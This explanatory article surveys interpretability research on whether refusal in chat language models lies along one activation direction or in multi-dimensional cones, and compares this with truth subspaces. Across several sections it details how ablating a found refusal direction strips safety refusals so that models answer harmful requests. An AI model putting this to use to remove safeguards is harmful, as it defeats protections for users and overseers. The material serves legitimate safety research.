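# One refusal direction versus multi-dimensional truth subspaces in language models

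## Directions in a model's activations, and what counting their dimensions means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the space of these lists largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers report at least two directions for truth, one that separates true statements from false ones in general and another whose sign flips when the statement contains "not".

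The figures of one dimension for refusal and two for truth can't be compared directly, because "dimension" means something different in each. The refusal figure comes mainly from changing a model's activations and watching what the model then does, while the truth figure comes mainly from using activations to predict whether a statement is true. "Dimension" has at least two further meanings in this literature.

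### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers that usually runs to several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an adjustment and adds it to what is already there:

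x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change at an early layer reaches every later layer. The stream's value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

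An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space with 4,000 axes, where the arithmetic is the same as in three dimensions. A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space that researchers take to represent some property. The component of an activation x along a direction r, written r·x, is how far x extends along r. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent properties as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version (all properties are directions) from a weak one (some are). They point out that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a property that fails the test isn't one of those represented as directions. They propose making each claim local by naming the model, the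 place in the model, the property and the dataset. The claim that refusal is one direction is shorthand for a local claim of this kind.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages, and dividing the vector by its length gives a direction.

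The other method is to train a linear probe, which scores an activation x as w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to give positive examples high scores and negative examples low ones. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

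The difference in means and the best probe can point in different directions even on clean data. Suppose an activation has two entries, s + u + v and v, where the label s is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and u and v are independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0). Scoring by the first entry alone gives an AUROC of about 0.84. The second entry carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first removes v and raises the AUROC to about 0.92, so the best probe points along (1, −1).

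Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this tilt as a weakness of trained probes. If the truth direction is not perpendicular to the direction of an unrelated feature, the probe tilts away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the other feature. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread inside each class, links the two methods. In the toy data, this correction turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use it to build a continuous family of directions from the difference in means to the covariance-adjusted probe.

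Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The toy probe and the toy difference in means have a cosine of 0.71. In real models, activation spaces have thousands of axes, and randomly chosen vectors in such a space are almost always close to orthogonal, so a cosine near 0 is weak evidence of a special relationship between two properties. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) stresses that cosine also depends on the units of the axes. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the scale of the first axis turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

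### Removing a direction and adding one

Researchers intervene on activations in two main ways. Directional ablation removes the component along a unit vector r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Activation addition, also called steering, adds a multiple a of the direction:

x' = x + a·r

If x = (3, 4, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of x along r is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5. Ablation subtracts 5r, which is (3, 4, 0), and leaves (0, 0, 1). Adding 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), to x instead gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the component along r from 5 to 7. The third entry stays at 1 in both cases because r has a zero there.

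Adding r shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablating r removes each activation's own component along r, which may be large or small. Replacing r with −r reverses the shift but does not change the ablation. The two operations are also usually applied differently. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at a single layer, for all tokens, but ablate the direction at every layer, so that no later layer can write it back into the residual stream.

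A vector's length also matters. Arditi and colleagues add the difference in means at its full length but ablate only its direction. Both interventions are legitimate, but Yao and colleagues object to treating evidence from the two as evidence about a single "refusal direction", because they involve different mathematical objects. Papers also differ in how they scale the multiplier a. Sadeghi and Becker scale it by the length of the activation they are changing, while others do not, so the same coefficient in two papers can produce changes of very different sizes.

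### Four counts of dimension

The reading count is the number of directions needed to read a label off the activations. A linear probe for a single yes/no label uses only one direction, but the count can be higher when the reading has to hold across several kinds of text in which the label lines up differently, or when the method picks its directions in a fixed order. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an answer is correct, using an ordered method called partial least squares. This method selects directions one at a time by how strongly they vary together with the label, and the paper tracks how probe performance changes as more directions are allowed. On the toy data, the method would pick (1, 0) first and reach 0.84, then need a second direction to reach 0.92. This gives a count of two for a label that a freely trained probe reads from one direction.

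The intervention count is the number of directions along which an intervention changes the model's behaviour. It depends on the intervention, the behaviour measured, and how much damage to the model's other behaviour the researcher tolerates, because a large enough change along almost any direction will alter the output by breaking the model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. Cho and colleagues bound the count by learning a small subspace (all weighted sums of a few directions, with positive or negative weights), swapping the part of the activation that lies in it between a correct and an incorrect example, and checking whether the model's prediction flips. The count is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that works.

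The cone count comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of some basis vectors with no negative weights:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The basis vectors b have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and the cone's dimension is the number of them. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is inside it, while (0.6, −0.8) is in the subspace but not in the cone. For a refusal cone, adding any direction inside it must also raise the chance of refusal steadily as the multiplier grows, and ablating that direction must stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving responses to harmless ones unchanged. The definition excludes negative weights because a reversed direction would push the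 behaviour the other way. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to truth, with flipped yes/no answers in place of refusals.

A two-dimensional cone does not by itself show that a model has two mechanisms. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the component along (1, 0). The orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1, both have a positive component along (1, 0), and so does every direction in the cone between them. Adding any of these pushes the behaviour the right way, so the cone has two dimensions even though the behaviour depends on only one. Ablation is a harder test. If an activation lies along (1, 0), ablating either vector removes only half of the component that matters, though that may be enough to change the behaviour if it switches at a threshold.

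The erasure count is the number of directions one must remove before no linear probe can recover the label. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives an iterative procedure, which trains a classifier, ablates its direction from all the data, and repeats on what remains until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common label. On the toy data, the first round removes (1, −1), but what remains still predicts the label with an AUROC of about 0.74, so the procedure needs a second round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) ablates the difference in means instead. On the toy data, one such removal is enough because it leaves only the noise v.

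### Why the counts disagree

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A yes/no label has two classes, whose averages differ along a single line, so removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to erase the label from the data used to compute the averages. This holds however the model represents the property, so erasing a label by removing one direction is not evidence that the property is one-dimensional.

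The guarantee covers only linear probes. If one class sits at 0 and the other splits evenly between −1 and +1, the averages match, but a nonlinear classifier can easily separate the classes. The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a collection of biographies from which no linear classifier can recover gender overall, although one trained only on the nurses might. Similarly, removing a single direction can equalise the averages of true and false statements across a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, while the averages still differ within each kind.

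Redundancy is another source of disagreement. Suppose a model writes a label into two entries of the activation, s + u and s + v, and its later layers depend only on the first. A probe on either entry alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Ablating the first entry removes the label's whole influence on behaviour, but a probe on the second still scores 0.92. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) distinguishes retention, which is how well a probe recovers the label from inside a chosen subspace, from leakage, which is how well a probe recovers it from everything outside. When both are high, the chosen subspace is only one of several from which a probe could recover the label, so we can learn little about the property as a whole from its dimension.

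### Reading a property and controlling it

In the redundancy example, a probe on the second entry reads the label well but doesn't show what the model does with it. Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claims about linear representation. Claims about formation concern whether a property becomes linearly readable in the activations, while claims about use concern whether later computation depends on that representation when it produces the output. A probe can support only claims about formation. To support a claim about use, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

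The direction that reads a property best may also be a poor one to steer along, even when the model uses the property. In the two-entry toy data, steering along the probe's direction (1, −1) raises the first entry and lowers the second. True and false statements have the same average second entry, so half of the change only affects noise. Changing units also has opposite effects on the difference in means and the probe's weights. If every value on one axis doubles, the difference in means doubles along that axis, but the probe's weight there must halve to give the same scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, which people confuse because computers store both as lists of the same length.

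Adding a vector to a model's activations may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore separately consider whether a direction that works under intervention is one the model uses in response to actual prompts, or only a latent property of the network.

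## How a single refusal direction was found and what it controls

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a "refusal circuit", the specific attention heads and neurons that lead a chat model to decline a harmful request, but found only a rough outline of it. In April 2024, they proposed a simpler hypothesis in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of their NeurIPS 2024 paper. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same feature partway through the model, and that the model writes a refusal once that feature is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and adding it should cause them.

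In the preview, the team credits Zou and colleagues with earlier work on injecting a direction. In 2023, Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Erasing refusal was harder. Rimsky and colleagues had steered models away from refusal, which changed their answers to multiple-choice questions but did not get them to answer open-ended harmful requests.

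### From 256 instructions to one vector

The team studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The training data were 128 harmful instructions from four existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Another 32 of each kind served as validation data. For each model, the team dropped harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, judging by the likely first word of its response.

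A chat template surrounds each request with fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. The team used activations only from the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between their activations must come from the text before them. The team computed the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions at each of these positions and each layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

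To choose one, the team tested each candidate on the validation instructions. As a quick proxy for refusal, they used the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" in "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered this probability most on harmful instructions. It also had to make refusal likely when added to harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on them almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from roughly the last fifth of the layers, because a vector so close to the output might do little more than make a particular word more likely.

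The chosen vector has therefore already passed small versions of both causal tests, and the main experiments check whether the result carries over to new instructions and full replies. The preview gives slightly stronger evidence than the paper does that adding the vector causes refusals, because in the preview the team chose the vector only for its ability to stop them.

### The two causal tests

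The team tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, disinformation and violations of privacy. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position while each model wrote its replies. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, classifies as safe.

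In Llama-3 8B, ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The strength of the effect and the layer and template position of the best vector varied across model families. General ability changed little, apart from a small drop on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The refusal score is the weaker of the two measures. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares phrase matching with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. When phrase matching flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in less direct language. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found phrase matching more reliable on their own data, where it agreed with human judgement on 90.0% of replies, compared with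 96.3% for a trained classifier.

Checking replies for stock refusal phrases can make ablation look more effective than it is, because refusals worded differently count as compliance. This may have happened with Llama-3 8B, where at least 14 of the 100 replies contained no stock phrase but were still classified as safe. These could be refusals in other words or vague, useless answers. But Llama Guard 2 classified 85 replies as unsafe, so the main result does not depend on the phrase list.

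To test addition, the team took 100 random harmless instructions from Alpaca and added the difference in means to the activations of every token at the layer the vector came from. At the template position where they extracted the vector, this moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. Models then refused requests they normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined, saying "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The team measured the effect with the refusal score alone, but any refusals the score missed would make the effect look smaller than it was.

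### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They call it necessary because the models rarely refused harmful requests when the component along this direction was ablated, and sufficient because adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. These results come from particular interventions on particular prompts, and they don't show that refusal has only one cause inside the model.

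Showing that one direction is necessary for refusal leaves open whether others are necessary too. Ablation also removes everything the direction encodes. If the direction encoded the model's recognition of harm, and refusal followed from that recognition, ablating it would stop refusals while leaving the later step that produces them intact.

The addition test has a different weakness, because adding the vector may produce activations that no ordinary prompt does. The test shows that the vector can trigger refusal, but not that it does so when a user types a harmful request. The ablation test is better evidence on that point, since it removes the vector's direction from the activations on real harmful requests.

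The ablation and addition tests together can't rule out a mechanism with two parts. Suppose a model refuses only when two separate entries in its activations both exceed 0.5. Harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and harmless prompts at (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). Ablating that direction moves the harmful prompts to (0, 0), which stops the refusals. Adding the vector moves the harmless prompts to (1, 1), which causes refusals. The vector passes both tests even though refusal depends on two signals. The model wouldn't refuse a prompt at (1, 0), which would show that both signals are needed, but the data contain no such prompt.

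### Recognising harm or deciding to refuse

The data used to find the refusal direction don't separate harm from refusal. Filtering increased the overlap between the two by keeping only harmful instructions the model was about to refuse and harmless instructions it was about to answer. The difference in means between these sets could therefore capture the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mixture. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* calls the vector a "refusal direction" for convenience and acknowledges that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

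Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds and compared them with harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the template grouped mostly by whether the model refused.

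They then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering a harmless request along the direction from the instruction token flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from template tokens, so this result suggests that their direction represents the decision to refuse. It also suggests that Gemma's warning about yoga was standard refusal wording, and that the model may never have judged yoga to be dangerous.

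Other results complicate that reading. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted harm and refusal directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal by layer 27. Joad and colleagues chose layer 12 as the best place to extract a direction for ablation in the closely related Llama-3 8B. If the two models are alike in this respect, the best direction for ablation comes from a depth where the harm and refusal directions are most similar.

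Joad and colleagues also compared the contrast vector built from refused harmful prompts with the one built from refused benign prompts, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. If the vectors represented only refusal, they should be nearly the same, so much of what the usual contrast captures is probably harmfulness.

Arditi and colleagues found that the chat model's refusal direction is already present in the corresponding base model, which has had no chat or safety training, and that it separates harmful from harmless instructions there. They suggest that later training repurposes an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a much weaker link in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers also release intermediate versions. The base model's own version of the direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's, while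 most chance alignments in a matched comparison fell below 0.070. The link is therefore real but small, and it did not grow over the later stages of pretraining.

These two findings are compatible because the chat model's direction can separate harmful from harmless text in the base model without being the direction that separates them most. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see which parts transferred refusal. A single harm direction accounted for about as much of the effect as a larger set of directions for moral content. On that evidence, a harm signal contributes to refusal but is distinct from it, which would explain why the usual contrast picks up both. However, the swapping experiment covered only one model, and in the same study Llama's refusals depended on moral content more broadly.

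### One good direction, and possibly others

The selection step also limits the claim. The team chose the best vector from a set of candidates, and finding one that works does not show that the rest of the activation space is irrelevant to refusal. All the candidates were differences in means, so the search could not have found a direction that this method doesn't produce.

The method does not always produce a good candidate direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied it to newer models, most candidates had side effects too large to meet the selection criteria, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is probably not the best, and describe their paper as an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found.

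In the preview, the team gave a further argument that refusal occupies a one-dimensional subspace. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, on the activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The first axis alone separated the two groups, which the team called strong evidence for their claim. The evidence is weak, because two groups of prompts chosen to differ sharply in one respect will often separate along the main axis, and the analysis doesn't show what the model does with the difference.

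*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors with different directions, including ones altered by orthogonal perturbations, produced equivalent behaviour in tests of five traits in two models. A vector that reliably changes refusal may therefore be one of many that would do so, and its success does not establish that it represents the concept of refusal.

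Newer models may not fit the pattern. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. Later work has also found more than one direction in the kinds of models the original paper covered. Joad and colleagues report distinct directions for refusals unrelated to harm, such as declining a request that is too vague to answer. Wollschläger and colleagues studied only harmful requests, and optimised directions for their effect on refusal instead of using the difference in means. They found several independent directions, and cones in which every direction affects refusal.

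## Cones and independent directions: refusal beyond one dimension

In their ICML 2025 paper, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by their effects on the model, rather than considering only differences in means. One practical reason was that in Qwen 2.5 7B, only one difference in means passed Arditi and colleagues' selection test.

### Searching for directions by their effects

The search starts from a random direction and improves it by gradient descent, changing it in many small steps that reduce a measure of error. The model's weights stay fixed. The error is low when adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it leaves the model's predictions on harmless requests unchanged.

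The team ran the search on seven chat models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The training data were 1,184 harmful instructions and as many harmless ones. They used a judge model instead of a list of stock refusal phrases to measure how often a model complied with the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

Without intervention, the compliance rate was between 0.3% and 9.1%. Ablating the optimised direction raised it to between 53.5% and 80.3%. Ablating the difference-in-means direction gave a rate within 2.3 points of this in every model, though the optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less. The more interesting question is whether the search could find directions that the older method could not.

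Another of the team's checks bears on the claim that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In Llama 3 8B, they trained a direction only to cause refusal when added, not to stop it when ablated. Ablating that direction gave a compliance rate of about 20%, compared with more than 80% when they trained for both aims. The model's refusals of real harmful requests may therefore barely depend on a direction that triggers refusal when added.

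### From one direction to a cone

The team then searched for refusal cones, the regions of activation space introduced earlier in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of weighted sums of orthogonal basis vectors, with no negative weights, and every direction in it has to pass both the addition test and the ablation test.

With two basis vectors, the cone contains b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, and it covers a quarter of the directions in their plane. Each further dimension halves that share, so a five-dimensional cone contains 1/32 of the directions in the subspace it spans.

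A toy model shows why the excluded directions fail. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two axes, and suppose the model refuses whenever the two entries of an activation add up to more than 2.5. A harmful request produces (2, 1), with a total of 3, so the model refuses. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 1), ablating b₂ leaves (2, 0), and ablating the direction of b₁ + b₂ leaves (0.5, −0.5). The totals are 1, 2 and 0, so the model stops refusing each time. Ablating the direction of b₁ − b₂ leaves (1.5, 1.5), which still has a total of 3, so the model still refuses. Adding b₁ − b₂ to a harmless activation doesn't change the total either, because it raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount.

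This model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, yet its refusals depend on a single number, the total. A refusal cone does rule out models in which either of two signals alone is enough for refusal. If the toy model refused whenever either entry exceeded 0.5, ablating b₁ from (2, 1) would leave (0, 1), and the model would still refuse. Then b₁ would fail the ablation test, so b₁ and b₂ would not span a refusal cone.

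### How large the cones are

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the dimension grew, however, the weakest sampled directions stopped working, and the decline was large at every model size in the Qwen 2.5 family.

The team notes that the basis vectors form the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. The same happens in the toy model. If the threshold for refusal falls from 2.5 to 1.5, ablating b₂ no longer works, because it leaves a total of 2, but ablating b₁ or b₁ + b₂ still does. If five entries contribute equally to the total, ablating one basis vector removes only a fifth of it, while ablating the direction in the middle of the cone removes all of it. We would therefore expect weak edges in large cones if all the directions acted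 on a single quantity, but several mechanisms of unequal strength could also produce them.

The figure of five dimensions applies the definition loosely, since the definition requires every direction to work. When no basis had all its vectors working, the team kept the one whose sampled directions did best. For Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at five dimensions, and the team suggests that this model does not support a cone of that size.

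Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones, and performance fell faster with dimension in the smaller models. The team suggests that a larger residual stream allows more distinct refusal directions, since the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 entries per activation and the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 1,536. But even 1,536 entries allow 1,536 mutually orthogonal directions, so the size of the stream can't by itself explain a limit near five. The comparison also covers only one family, and its models differ in more than the width of the stream.

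The number of dimensions also depends on the intervention. In the Qwen 2.5 models, adding nearly any sampled direction still caused refusals, even in cones where ablating the weaker directions no longer stopped them. It is easier to make these models refuse than to stop them refusing, so a cone defined by addition alone would have more dimensions.

The team also tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and counted a harmful request as answered if ablating any one of them produced an answer. More attempts raise the success rate by chance, so for comparison they ablated one optimised direction and sampled the same number of varied replies. The cone did better with few attempts, but with many, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

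In the same test, the success rate rose with the dimension of the cone and levelled off at four. The team takes this to mean that Gemma 2 2B does not support larger refusal cones. That is plausible, but failing to find a fifth basis vector is weaker evidence than finding one, and a better search might still succeed.

### Why orthogonal directions can affect each other

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, which is easy to mistake for independence. If r and v are orthogonal, then ablating v leaves the component along r exactly as it was:

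r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Ablating one of two orthogonal directions leaves the component along the other unchanged only at the moment of ablation. The next layer computes its output from the whole activation, including the changed part, and adds that output to the residual stream. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along r and 1 along v, and the next layer adds the v component to the r component. Normally the r component becomes 2. If a researcher ablates v first, the layer adds 0 and the r component stays at 1, which is half its normal value even though r and v are orthogonal.

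Wollschläger and colleagues found this in real models. They used their search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. They then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation in each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

If ablating a new refusal direction also weakens the old one, the ablation may stop refusals only because the new direction feeds into the old one. The two directions would then be stages of one process and would count as one mechanism.

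### Directions that leave each other alone

The team therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

Here "x with v ablated" is the activation after ablating v at that layer and all earlier ones. Any influence of v on r through the intervening layers shows up as a change in the first equation.

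The criterion uses cosine similarity, which depends on both the component along the direction and the length of the whole activation. If x = (3, 4), its cosine with the first axis is 0.6. Ablating the second axis leaves (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 even though the component along the first axis is still 3. This distortion is small when the ablated direction accounts for little of the activation's length.

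In practice, the team penalized any change in these cosines during the search, so the directions they found satisfy the equations only approximately. The penalty covered the first 90% of layers, because applying it closer to the output would have constrained the model's replies too much.

They then built a set of directions one by one. Each new direction had to control refusal and be independent of the difference in means and of every direction already in the set. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the one that worked best on validation data. They ended with five independent directions per model.

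Ablating any of these directions stopped refusals significantly more often than ablating a random vector, but the effect shrank with each further direction. The team suggests that either the search gets harder because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, or the model has only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

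The team's main evidence that the directions involve different mechanisms comes from ablating several at once in Gemma 2 2B. The compliance rate rose with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means, and further gains were small. By comparison, ablating several differences in means from different layers together did no better than ablating one. The team concludes that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

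In the toy model from the cone section, though, ablating several directions also does more than ablating one. Ablating b₁ from (2, 1) leaves a total of 1, and ablating both axes leaves 0. If a later layer computes refusal from the total and writes the result along a third axis, then ablating either direction doesn't change the component along the other. The effects of the two ablations add up, yet the model has one refusal mechanism, which depends only on the total. The comparison with differences in means doesn't settle whether a model has one mechanism or several, because vectors that the same method extracts from neighbouring layers are probably similar, and ablating near-copies should add little in either case.

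Representational independence shows that neither direction acts by changing the other. It does not show whether both directions feed into the same later computation. Testing that would require tracing how later layers use each direction.

### How many directions steering needs

A researcher who wants to control refusal may care less about how many directions work than about how many to use at once. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the size t of the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. They score an intervention by the share of replies that show the intended change and are still coherent. If S(k) is the score for a subspace of k dimensions, they expect two properties, for addition and ablation alike:

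S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k is below t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k is t or more

Control should improve, or at least not get worse, until the subspace is large enough, and further dimensions should then add little.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. To build each subspace, they took the differences between the activations in 200 contrasting pairs and extracted directions from them in one of three ways. K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and averages each cluster, so k = 1 gives the ordinary difference in means. Principal component analysis finds the main axes of the differences after subtracting their average, and singular value decomposition does the same without subtracting it.

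The study separates two kinds of refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, the researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they paired a refusing reply with a compliant reply to the same harmless question.

They tested addition on 50 harmless requests and ablation on 50 prompts in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to decline harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. They sampled three replies to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each one.

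One dimension was enough for safety refusals in both models. Adding a single direction scored close to the best result for addition. Ablating a single direction stopped refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the prompt also told the model to decline them. All three extraction methods gave effective directions in Qwen, and two did in Llama, which fits the finding that refusal has several working directions. With three or five dimensions, ablation in Qwen began to make the replies less coherent, and the score fell.

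For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. In Llama, the score for addition with K-means levelled off at about three dimensions, but ablation had little effect in any of the four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused, but it also made many replies incoherent. The subspaces from safety refusals did little to stop a model from obeying an instruction to refuse everything.

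Wang and colleagues' result for safety refusals agrees with the cone result better than it appears from the numbers. Every direction in a refusal cone must control refusal by itself, so a model with a true refusal cone of any size has a steering dimensionality of one. Their result is harder to reconcile with the finding that ablating four or more independent directions in Gemma 2 2B worked better than ablating the difference in means, though the two studies used different models and directions. A small gain could also have gone undetected in the newer study, because with 50 prompts a score near 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if each prompt counts as one observation.

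The failure of five dimensions in general contexts does not show that this kind of refusal has more than five. The subspaces contain only the directions that the three extraction methods return, and a method that misses the relevant direction will fail at any small k. The researchers also contrasted activations at the end of finished replies, which may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. By default, they ablated only in the middle third of the layers, while Arditi and colleagues ablated in all of them. An optimised search like Wollschläger and colleagues' could test whether any small subspace works.

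*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that refusals outside harmful requests are more spread out. It takes substantially more principal components to capture 80% of the variance in activations from over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, than in activations from refused harmful requests. This count measures how widely the activations spread, which depends on the variety of topics in the prompts as well as on refusal, so it can't be taken as the number of directions that control refusal.

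### Whether the model ordinarily uses these directions

Gradient descent favours any direction that changes the output as intended, even if it works through a computation that ordinary prompts never trigger. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers swap part of an activation between two prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to ablation.

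Suppose the first entry of an activation is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The second entry is 0 for every prompt, and a negative value there would make the model stop refusing. Harmful requests then have activation (2, 0). Ablating either entry alone has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is already 0. But ablating the direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), and the model stops refusing. This direction passes the ablation test even though the model uses neither entry to refuse.

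Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind inside the feed-forward parts of a model, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, which supports the refusal work, because Wollschläger and colleagues intervene there. But some directions in the residual stream may also have no effect on later layers.

The argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* rests on directions that can be added to a steering vector without changing what the model does. In the paper's most striking case, two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine of −0.54 and gave nearly the same sentiment scores. That result needs some caution, since the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

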